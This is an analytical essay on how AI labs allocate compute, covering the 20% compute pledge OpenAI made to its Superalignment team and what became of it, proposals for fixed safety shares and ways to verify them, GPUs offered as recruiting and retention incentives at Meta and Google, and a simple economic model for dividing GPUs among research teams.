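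A lab also has less reason to pay for safety than the public does. Suppose a safety project would use 1,000 GPUs for a year, costing about $17.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar accident by one in ten thousand. The expected benefit to the world is $100 million. But if the company can lose at most $100 billion, its expected benefit is only $10 million, and a manager who calculates correctly on the company's behalf will refuse. A rule or a binding promise could change that decision, even though more foresight would not.

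A guaranteed share does not have to leave GPUs idle, since the scheduler can lend out unused ones as it does with any other unused quota. Managers lose only the power to reassign those GPUs permanently when something more urgent comes up.

### The call for one third

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known call for a fixed share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use, so that this funding would be comparable to what they spend on making AI more capable. They cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, but gave no more precise basis for the one-third figure.

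They asked for a share of the budget rather than of compute. Suppose a lab spends $8 billion on R&D compute and $2 billion on research staff. A third of the total is $3.3 billion. Even if all the staff worked on safety, the lab would still have to spend $1.3 billion on compute for safety research, or about 17% of its compute budget. With a more typical mix of staff, the share of compute would be closer to a third. The press release, which Scimex carried as *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, shortened the phrase to "at least one-third of their budgets", which for Google would include the money it spends on Search and YouTube.

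The call by Bengio and colleagues covers interpretability (finding out how a model works inside), tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse, but also making models more reliable in unfamiliar situations and reducing bias. Labs already do some of this to improve their products. Bengio and colleagues also caution that training bigger models with more computing power can improve capabilities but won't by itself solve these problems. That supports spending more on people and ideas at least as much as it supports reserving GPUs.

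### OpenAI's pledge of July 2023

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made a promise about compute. *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, for systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

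The plan needed a lot of compute because the team meant to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at enormous scale. Leike wrote at the time that 20% of compute was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. The team instead received a share of OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers who started a new project between budget meetings could ask for extra GPUs, called flex compute, but the sources said leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president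 of research, told the team about the refusals, and others took part in the decisions, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

On this account, nobody turned the public pledge into a quota. The Superalignment team requested GPUs like any other team, and the people who judged its requests also had to supply a flagship model and a fast-growing product. The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

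The sources disagreed about when the team's problems with compute began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favour. Altman returned within days after a staff revolt, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the problems got worse after this, but one disputed that and said the team had faced them from the start.

If the five are right, the team suffered mainly because it lost Sutskever, whom the sources described as the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. If the sixth is right, the pledge had little effect even while the chief scientist was co-leading the team, which would be a stronger reason not to rely on voluntary promises. Both accounts could be partly right, since the team could have been short of GPUs in the summer and even shorter by the winter.

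Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. On 17 May he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Goldman and Kahn (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

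In a reply on X, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike, wrote that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", and called for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about controlling future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, Altman and Brockman don't dispute the claims about compute.

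The sources were anonymous, and members of a disbanded team have reason to be resentful. But they also had a financial reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back vested equity from former staff who criticised it. Leike made the central complaint under his own name. The team was therefore almost certainly short of GPUs, though the size of the shortage is less certain. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated OpenAI for The New Yorker, in an article that thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #16*. They found that the team had received only 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

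### What 20% could have meant

One of the sources told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In each case, the promise referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total compute was growing quickly.

Suppose OpenAI's capacity was 1 in 2023 and grew to 2.5, 6 and 15 over the next three years. These growth figures are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI. The table shows the safety share of each year's total capacity.

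| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (total 1) | Year 2 (total 2.5) | Year 3 (total 6) | Year 4 (total 15) | All four years (total 24.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 each year | 20% | 8% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.05 each year | 5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 for three years, then 0.17 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has that year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

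Many people took the pledge to mean what the last row of the table describes. The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Over four years, that share comes to about six times as much compute as 0.2 each year, and nearly 25 times as much as 0.05 each year. The real gap would probably have been wider, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, faster than any step in the table.

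The wording also makes it difficult to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI had until July 2027 to use the compute. It had pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. Even the 1–2% that the team reportedly received is close to the 2% in the second row of the table, though it isn't clear what total the 1–2% refers to.

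The plan was to build an automated researcher first and run it at scale later, so saving most of the compute for the fourth and final year would have made some sense. But the team also needed compute for early experiments, or it would have had nothing to run that year. When OpenAI disbanded the team, it also removed the people most likely to ask for the rest of the compute.

### Objections to a fixed share

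Some people who want more safety work oppose a separate allocation for it. They think safety belongs inside model development, where the people training a model can see it misbehave and correct it before release. A separate team with its own chips may study problems that the real model doesn't have, or invent remedies that nobody adopts. Altman and Brockman's "harmony of safety and capabilities" expresses this view, and OpenAI went further when it merged its safety and research organisations in July 2026.

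The difficulty is that the same leaders then rank safety projects against everything else, and a guaranteed share is meant to avoid that competition. But a lab could do both, by seating its safety researchers with the model teams and giving them a GPU quota that the model teams can't take.

The boundary of safety research is also unclear. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI named it in 2023 as a current technique for alignment, but it is also a large part of what made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. If a lab spends 6% of its R&D compute on safety and 20% on post-training, it can report 16% for safety by reclassifying half of the post-training, without running any new experiments. A lab under pressure to meet a target would be tempted to do this.

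Another objection is that safety research may not need so much compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute is a poor measure of a lab's total effort on safety. A researcher who designs a test for deception or reads through a model's answers may spend weeks on work that needs only a few GPUs. A fifth of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would have been about 350,000 H100 equivalents. For a team of 25 people, the size of Superalignment, that is 14,000 each, far more than they could use well.

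Coding agents weaken this objection, because a small team can now direct many experiments at once, and OpenAI planned from the beginning to use automated researchers. Some experiments also need the lab's strongest model, which takes a lot of compute to run. Leaders repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for flex compute, so that team evidently had uses for more than it got, whatever safety researchers need on average. The objection is stronger against a very large share, such as a fifth of all compute, than against having any guarantee at all.

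### Where the compute would come from

Giving safety research more GPUs leaves fewer for serving customers or for research that makes models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab that divides a growing stock of compute among all three uses. In the model, a regulator tries to keep the total risk of catastrophe as low as possible without taking too much service from customers or delaying any new capability past a deadline.

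If the lab takes compute for safety research from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before and safety researchers have more compute to work with. If it takes the compute from capability research, new capabilities arrive later. Safety researchers then have more time before each one, but the world also spends longer exposed to the risks of each capability level, and customers wait longer for better models. Which source hurts customers less depends on how much they will gain once the period of rapid progress ends. If that gain is above a certain threshold, customers would lose too much from the delay, so the lab should take compute only from them. Below the threshold, it should also take some from capability research.

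With Gan's baseline numbers, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly in the early years, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is instead 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. The starting probabilities and the rate at which compute turns into safety are assumptions, so these results can't be used to estimate the actual risk. The advice to start early is more useful, and it is the opposite of saving most of a pledge's compute for its fourth year.

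Gan also tested rules under which the lab commits to a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. In the model, committing early does only slightly worse than waiting to find out, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That exception applies to a lab that counts ordinary post-training towards its safety share, so the model gives such a lab a reason to be careful about committing in advance.

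Other proposals would set the share directly. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect, along with a monthly ceiling on risk. In November 2026, a LessWrong user more modestly suggested tying the share to how capable models have become. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that labs commit to giving safety 25% of their compute once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance, and more as scores rise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on the index.

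The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost at the lower end. The 205 seems to come from a comparison of disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion and the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion, and assumes that the danger doubles with every five points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 would then multiply the danger by almost 150, raising the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion. ptd admits that this is heavily simplified, and there is little reason to prefer 205 to 195 or 215. The idea of a trigger is still useful, because a lab may be more willing to promise a large share for a future in which its models are dangerous than to give up GPUs today, and it would have time to hire people who could use them. The risk is that the lab would have to keep its promise when competition for compute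 is fiercest.

### What would make a pledge checkable

OpenAI's pledge didn't specify what total the 20% would come from, over what period it would be used, whose work would count, or what counted as safety work. A lab could make a checkable pledge by committing to use at least 10% of its R&D GPU-hours each quarter on projects from a published list, whichever team runs them, and to report the result a month later. The amount would grow with the lab because it is a share of the GPU-hours the lab actually uses. With a quarterly minimum, a shortfall would show up within months, and the lab couldn't leave most of the promised work until the last year.

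An outsider would still need records to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Romeo Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what these could look like. Each lab would log every workload with its owner, the type and number of GPU-hours, the model and data involved, and any further jobs the workload started. It would convert different chips into a common unit, sort the workloads into categories, estimate how much capacity sat idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. The lab would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as not advancing capabilities, so that readers could judge the labels.

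They want labs to publish these reports where lying carries a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that labs produce under California's SB 53 and later in financial disclosures. They reason that a chief executive who is liable for the numbers will want to check them internally first, an incentive to keep count that OpenAI's leaders lacked in 2023.

Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a slowdown, so they define capabilities research more broadly than a safety team would. They include any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. This closes the post-training loophole, but it also excludes some real safety work, and a lab's safety share would look smaller by this measure than by its own. In their example of a lab that is not slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D and 4% to other R&D. They concede that capabilities research is hard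 to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

They also think that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if labs tried to cheat. That may be enough to verify that a lab has cut its capabilities research from two thirds of its compute to a fifth. If the 6% means percentage points of total compute, the error is too large to verify a safety share of 4%, and auditors would have to examine the safety projects one by one.

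### Disclosures and demands in late 2026

In an analysis published on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. No comparable figure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta appears to be public.

Six per cent is far below a third, though the third referred to budgets. It can still be a lot of compute. If half of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 went to R&D, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI that year, 6% of that half would be about 36,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% of the company's total compute. The smallest cluster that Epoch AI assumed for training GPT-4.5 was close to that size.

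The 6% figure covers a single week, which may not be typical, particularly if a large training run was starting or finishing, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. The company has not promised to keep the share at 6%. EconoTimes reported that the analysis included reserving compute for safety as an example of how to influence the pace of AI development, not as a commitment. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would have access to internal data and monitor figures like this one. A series published by these evaluators over several quarters would be the first real test of whether safety's share falls when a lab is short of GPUs.

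In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring systems watch what models do and flag or block dangerous actions. The overhead is large, but it goes to guarding the models OpenAI already has, so it doesn't count as a share for safety research. The 2023 pledge was meant to give researchers GPUs to find out why a model misbehaves or how to control the next one.

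Researchers have more leverage over their employers than Leike's team had, but they don't seem to be using it to ask for a fixed share. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes staff pushing OpenAI to work with state lawmakers on regulation, and more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backing a petition to pace frontier AI development. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. None of the demands Curi reports is about compute for safety teams. Perhaps the researchers expect a slowdown to free compute for safety anyway. Gan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for using the time gained from a slowdown for safety research.

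By early October 2026 OpenAI had also signed an accord with the president. Curi mentions it without giving its terms, and it is unclear whether it covers compute for safety research. A promise to maintain a safety team would not guarantee that team compute, because a company could keep the promise with a team that has to ask for GPUs every quarter, as Superalignment did.

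## Compute per researcher as a recruiting offer

A few dozen AI researchers are in such demand that they can bargain for GPUs before they join a lab. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, spent the summer of 2025 recruiting them after Llama 4, Meta's latest language model, disappointed. In July he told Lessin (2025), in *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook*, that people he hired for other parts of Meta used to ask how large their scope would be, but AI researchers told him, "I want the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs." He expected Meta to have "by far the most compute per researcher", and thought this would help it do the work and attract the best people.

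### The case for few people and many chips

Zuckerberg wants the smallest group that can "fit the whole thing in their head". A group of 50 has 1,225 pairs of people who might need to keep each other informed, and a group of 500 has almost 125,000. Most of those pairs never need to talk, but somebody has to work out which ones do, and a researcher with few reports spends less time on that.

Zuckerberg said that he needed 50 or 70 top researchers, and that their pay was small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars he might spend on compute. *Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), put the typical offer at $200 million over four years. Zuckerberg said that many of the published numbers were wrong, but at that price 70 researchers would cost $14 billion. If Meta spent $200 billion on compute over the same four years, the researchers would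 cover their cost by getting 7% more out of it.

A researcher paid $50 million a year costs about $137,000 a day, while 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour cost $48,000 a day. A lab paying that salary has a strong reason not to make the researcher wait for GPUs, provided that extra chips speed up the work.

Rivals may also find compute harder to match than pay. In *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals*, Palazzolo interpreted Zuckerberg as comparing Meta with firms such as OpenAI, which are sometimes short of Nvidia chips. Such a lab can raise money to match a salary, but it has to take GPUs from its own teams to match an offer of GPUs. Meta could pay for its data centres with its advertising profits.

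The evidence that recruits really want more compute per researcher is weak, because it comes mainly from Zuckerberg. He was speaking while newspapers were reporting signing bonuses of $100 million, and he had an interest in giving another reason why people were joining. Recruits also make a better impression by asking about GPUs than about money. Their interest in compute is still plausible, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

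### What the ratio counts

Compute per researcher is a lab's research compute divided by its number of researchers. If a lab with 100,000 GPUs and 100 researchers reserves 90% of the GPUs for joint training runs and serving users, 10,000 remain for experiments, and the lab's leaders may control most of those.

| What is counted | GPUs per person |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 GPUs, divided among 100 researchers | 1,000 |
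| The 10,000 left for experiments, divided among 100 researchers | 100 |
| Ten leaders control 9,000 of the 10,000: each leader | 900 |
| The other 90 researchers share 1,000: each researcher | 11 |

A recruiter could truthfully quote the first figure to someone who will get the last.

The number of researchers is just as easy to adjust. Epoch AI estimated that Meta Superintelligence Labs was using the equivalent of a million H100s in December 2025. Its best-known group, TBD Lab, reportedly had about 50 members that September (Fortune, 2025), which would make 20,000 each. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) put the whole organisation at several thousand roles, and if that means 3,000, the average falls to 333. OpenAI had 1.74 million and a research organisation of about 500, or roughly 3,500 each. Meta is therefore far ahead of OpenAI if only TBD Lab is counted, and far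 behind if the whole organisation is. Neither comparison is fair, since the rest of Meta's lab needs GPUs too, and many of its people are not researchers.

A lab can also raise compute per researcher by cutting staff, without buying more GPUs. If an organisation of 3,000 people cuts 600 jobs, average compute per remaining person rises by 25%.

The ratio also doesn't measure how long a researcher can keep the chips. Suppose one lab guarantees 50 GPUs for two years, while another offers 200 but has a 20% chance of permanently withdrawing them at the end of each quarter. The second offer provides about twice as much compute on average, but the researcher has only about a one-in-five chance of still having the GPUs in the eighth quarter. Someone planning a two-year project might sensibly choose the 50.

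### What recruits found at Meta

Zuckerberg put Meta's AI groups under one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he made Alexandr Wang, former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang also led TBD Lab (short for "to be determined"), where most of the star recruits worked. Zuckerberg wanted to shield this group from Meta's bureaucracy and gave it a separate space next to his office, according to *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company* (Tan, 2025).

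The separation did not end the competition for GPUs. In August a former insider said that bureaucracy and internal competition for resources Meta had promised, such as computing power, had frustrated some of the recruits. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* (Murphy, Criddle and Hammond, 2025) reported this along with Meta's reply that it believed TBD Lab had "the greatest compute-per-researcher in the industry".

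Meta's reply could be true and still not answer the complaint, because a lab with the highest average compute per researcher in the industry can still fail to give a particular person the GPUs it promised. The complaint is also weak evidence, because it comes from one anonymous person who described other people's frustration and gave no figures.

Among Meta's recruits, Ethan Knight left after only weeks, and Avi Verma, formerly of OpenAI, went through onboarding but never showed up for his first day. Four people told Murphy and colleagues that Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, had signed paperwork to return to OpenAI shortly before Meta named him chief AI scientist. Meta said Zhao had led the scientific work from the start and that it had waited until the team was in place to formalize his title. None of the three has publicly blamed a shortage of GPUs.

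In October Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from its product and infrastructure groups and from FAIR, its older research lab. It spared TBD Lab, which kept hiring. Wang told staff in a memo seen by Axios that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision. This applied Zuckerberg's argument for small groups to existing staff. Meta did not say who got the GPUs the laid-off employees had been using, so outsiders can't tell whether FAIR's remaining researchers each got more or the chips went to the newcomers.

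Wang also disagreed with Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, who wanted his team to use Instagram and Facebook data to train a model that would improve feeds and advertising, according to a Slashdot summary of a New York Times report. Wang thought the team should catch up with OpenAI and Google instead. The outcome matters to a recruit as much as the number of GPUs does, because a researcher who must use 1,000 GPUs for advertising has little room for other research.

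The Times reported that Meta had asked Bosworth to cut $2 billion from the budget of Reality Labs, his augmented-reality glasses division (Keegan and Molla, *Reports*). The money was reportedly meant for Wang's team, though Meta disputes this. At $2 an hour, $2 billion would rent about 114,000 GPUs for a year. If the report is right, cuts to Bosworth's division helped fund the newcomers' compute, which gave him reason to resent them.

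Meta released the new organisation's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, also from SemiAnalysis, found that Muse Spark trailed two openly released Chinese models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They tried its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, before its release in July and judged it about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, for general agentic work. They were optimistic about Meta, but even in their best case Meta would not catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI until the end of the year. In early December the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

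If Meta was right about its compute per researcher in August 2025, a very high ratio was not enough to produce a leading model within eight months. That was not a fair deadline, because Meta was still assembling the team and was changing its data, managers and data centres at the same time. Those other changes also mean that nobody can credit the later improvement to the ratio. Patel and colleagues traced Llama 4's failure partly to competing research directions and the lack of a leader to choose between them, a problem that more GPUs per researcher would not have solved.

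Meta kept hiring despite the disputes. Kan and colleagues list Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, both formerly of OpenAI, among those who joined after the first wave. In April 2026 Meta also hired three people from the team that secures OpenAI's compute, though one had quit by July over the culture of Meta's infrastructure organisation.

### Compute as a way to keep people

A lab can also offer GPUs to keep someone who is about to leave. Anna Goldie turned down such an offer from Google before she founded Ricursive Intelligence. She said in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star that her company has since obtained about as much compute as Google offered her to stay. In hindsight, then, the amount of compute can't explain her choice. By leaving, she gained control over the compute and presumably a large share in the company.

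One refusal doesn't show that such offers fail, because reporters are more likely to cover a researcher who leaves than one who accepts 500 extra GPUs and stays. Google may have kept many people this way.

The offer is attractive to a lab because the lab owns whatever the researcher discovers with the GPUs, which partly offsets their cost. A cash bonus brings the lab no such return. For the researcher, cash has the advantage, because they keep it after leaving the lab but lose access to the GPUs.

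Using compute as a recruiting offer can also do harm inside the lab. If managers give extra GPUs to people with outside offers, others learn that the quickest way to get GPUs is to find an outside offer. A loyal researcher with a better project then loses out to a colleague who is willing to threaten to leave, and the lab has to give up more GPUs to meet the next threat.

Noam Shazeer's departure from Google is harder to interpret. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back from his startup, Character.AI. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that, less than two years later, he sent one of his teams a note saying that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

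The order of events doesn't establish why Shazeer left Google. *硅谷AI现状*, from the Chinese outlet 量子位, attributes the move to a lack of compute, but it retells foreign press reports and offers no evidence of its own. In his farewell message, quoted in *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026), Shazeer praises his Google colleagues and calls the decision difficult, but gives no reason for it.

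Shazeer may have had other reasons for leaving Google. Sam Altman wrote that he had wanted to work with him since the very beginning of OpenAI, so the company's interest in him long predated the cut. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) reports that he was to focus on research into methods for building models at OpenAI, and he may have preferred that to leading Gemini with several other people. SemiAnalysis lists him among several people who left Google, and he may have shared its doubts about Google's conviction.

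It would help to know when he began talking to OpenAI. If the talks began before the cut, the cut can't have prompted them, though he may still have decided to leave because of it. Managers might also have moved chips away from his team because they expected him to leave, but nobody has reported this. The case is better evidence of how reliable promises of compute are than of why he left, because neither the $2.7 billion nor his rank protected the team's allocation.

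量子位 also reports that Demis Hassabis had long been unhappy about the compute available for his projects, and that this had some influence on his decision to step down as DeepMind's chief executive. The same caution applies to this claim.

### Pay, shares, mission and colleagues

Recruits choose between whole offers, so it is rarely clear how much the GPUs mattered. Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models, joined Meta in July 2025. His contract was worth $200 million over several years, according to Bloomberg figures in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple had explored using another company's models for its assistant, Siri, instead of those from Pang's group. Meta offered him more money, probably more compute, and certainty that his work would be needed, and any one of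 these might have been enough to persuade him.

The Decoder reported that Meta made offers that summer to more than a dozen of the roughly 50 employees of Thinking Machines Lab, with at least one offer worth over $1 billion, and that at first nobody accepted. Meta could offer more money and more GPUs than a startup of that size. Those who stayed must have either valued something else more, perhaps their shares in a young company, its aims or their colleagues, or doubted that Meta would keep its promises. Some later changed their minds, including co-founder Andrew Tulloch, who had joined Meta by October.

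Pay probably has to reach a certain level before the rest of the offer matters. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, told Fortune (2025) that Zuckerberg's calls to potential hires came with a minimum of $2 million a year. An AI researcher called that figure "not outrageous at all" and probably low for pretraining specialists. When several labs will pay that much, a candidate can choose based on compute or colleagues. Someone who is already rich may care less about another $10 million than about running an experiment that isn't possible anywhere else.

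Offering recruits strong colleagues partly conflicts with offering them more compute per researcher, because each good researcher who joins reduces the average compute available to the others. Amy Anton, who once led DeepMind's North American recruiting and now finds AI staff for the venture firm Lightspeed, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a famous hire attracts others. But she added that a team also needs cohesion, and that very public contests for stars can make existing staff feel undervalued. In July 2025 she said Meta might "have attrition problems", and the first departures came within weeks.

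### Why the promise is hard to enforce

A promise of 1,000 GPUs is much harder to write into a contract than a bonus, which is a definite sum the employee can sue for if the company withholds it. The contract would have to specify the type of chip, because today's GPUs will be worth less in three years. It would also have to specify whether the chips are close enough together to run one large job and whether another team's job can preempt the researcher's. Otherwise the lab could keep its promise by providing old GPUs at low priority. No published account of Meta's offers mentions terms like these.

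Even if the lab clearly broke such a contract, a court would struggle to put a value on the loss, because nobody knows what a cancelled experiment would have found.

Recruiters can also promise more compute than the lab has without lying. If each of 50 recruits understands "plenty of compute" to mean 1,000 GPUs, they expect 50,000 in total, five times what the lab in the earlier example has left for experiments. The shortage appears only after they have all arrived. By then, the executive who made the promise may have left or lost the argument to someone with a more urgent project, and a successor may not feel bound by it.

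If a lab doesn't supply the GPUs it promised, the researcher's main remedy is to leave. But when a lab spreads pay over four years, someone who leaves after one year usually gives up most of it. The researcher therefore has a financial reason to stay, but nothing comparable obliges the lab to keep supplying GPUs. A lab's reputation gives researchers some protection. Zuckerberg told Lessin that only five or six places in the world have a lot of great researchers, and in a field that small, candidates can ask former employees how many GPUs they actually got. This protects famous recruits better than unknown ones, whose complaints reach fewer people.

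To make its compute offer credible, a lab could promise recruits a GPU quota for a fixed term and agree to pay into their research budgets whenever it provided less. If a researcher were short 500 GPUs for 90 days, the lab would owe about $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Renting replacements at the $11.50 per GPU-hour that Google pays SpaceX would cost $12.4 million. Because rental prices rise in a shortage, a payment fixed in advance would buy the least compute when the lab is most likely to take the GPUs back.

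## How much extra compute speeds research

A famous recruit with 1,000 GPUs won't discover ten times as much as a colleague with 100. If a lab knew how much more the recruit would discover, it could settle many of its arguments about GPUs by calculation. No lab has published such a figure, but economists have a simple rule for dividing a scarce resource, and since 2025 researchers have tried several times to measure what compute contributes to AI research.

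### The best division on paper

The more GPUs a team already has, the less extra ones usually help. Researchers try their most promising ideas first, so additional GPUs go to weaker ideas. Experiments that run at the same time may also duplicate each other, and researchers can't use the result of one to plan another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, accounts for this overlap by assuming that twice the research effort produces less than twice the progress.

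When returns diminish like this, a lab gets the most from its GPUs if each team's last GPU adds the same amount to the lab's output. Otherwise, managers could raise total output by moving a GPU from a team where it adds less to one where it would add more.

Suppose a team's output is *a* × *x*^*b*, where *x* is its number of GPUs, *a* is how productive the team is, and *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly returns diminish. With *b* = 0.5, doubling a team's GPUs raises its output by 41%, and doubling its output takes four times the GPUs. One more GPU adds about *a* × *b* × *x*^(*b* − 1). If *b* is the same for every team, total output is highest when one more GPU would add the same amount to each team's output. This happens when each team's share of the GPUs is proportional to *a*^(1/(1 − *b*)), which is *a* squared for *b* = 0.5.

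Suppose a lab has 1,000 GPUs and three teams, which work on images, training data and reasoning and have *a* values of 1, 2 and 4. The squares of these values are 1, 4 and 16, which add up to 21, so the image team should get 1/21 of the GPUs, or about 48.

| Team | True *a* | Best share | GPUs | Share if managers think the image team's *a* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1 | 4.8% | 48 | 10.1% |
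| Training data | 2 | 19.0% | 190 | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 4 | 76.2% | 762 | 71.9% |

The reasoning team is four times as productive as the image team but gets 16 times as many GPUs. The lab still should not give it all the GPUs, because total output would then be 13% below the best possible. Splitting the GPUs equally would put output 12% below the best possible.

The last column shows that the image team more than doubles its share of GPUs by overstating its productivity by half. The other teams, which lose GPUs, have more reason to object than the chief scientist does, because the lab's total output falls by only about 0.5%. The loss is small because the GPUs that move are nearly as useful to the image team as they were to the other teams.

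These shares depend heavily on *b*. If returns diminish faster, with *b* = 0.3, the best shares are 9%, 25% and 66%. With *b* = 0.8, they are 0.1%, 3% and 97%, which is close to what supporters of a flagship-first policy want. Managers who agree about which team is best can therefore still disagree about how much compute to give it.

### When a small share is worth nothing

Under the formula, even a single GPU is of some use. But an experiment below a certain size teaches researchers little about the models their lab cares about.

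Suppose the image team can't learn anything with fewer than 100 GPUs. The 48 that the formula gives it would then be wasted. If the lab gave the team 100 and divided the other 900 among the other teams, output would be 0.5% lower than in the original example. If it gave the team none, output would be 2.4% lower, so it should give the team 100. But if the minimum were above about 180 GPUs, the lab would do better to give the image team none, because meeting the minimum would take too much from the other teams.

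Comparing how much each team gains from its last GPU no longer finds the best division. If the image team has no GPUs, giving it one is useless, but giving it 100 would be worthwhile. Managers have to compare whole projects, and sometimes reject a good one completely instead of giving every team a few GPUs. This may be why OpenAI's research leaders tell people that they can't fund a project for now.

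The image team could also take turns. Its 48 GPUs for a year equal about 190 GPUs for three months, which is more than both the 100 GPUs and the dividing line. A budget of GPU time, like the one Ai2 introduced, lets a team save up this way.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer GPUs?

A lab can also spend its money on people. Whether a team of 20 with 100 GPUs could match a team of 10 with 200 depends on how easily researchers' effort can replace compute. Researchers who think more carefully can choose better experiments and need fewer of them. But they eventually have to test an idea in a large model, however carefully they have thought about it.

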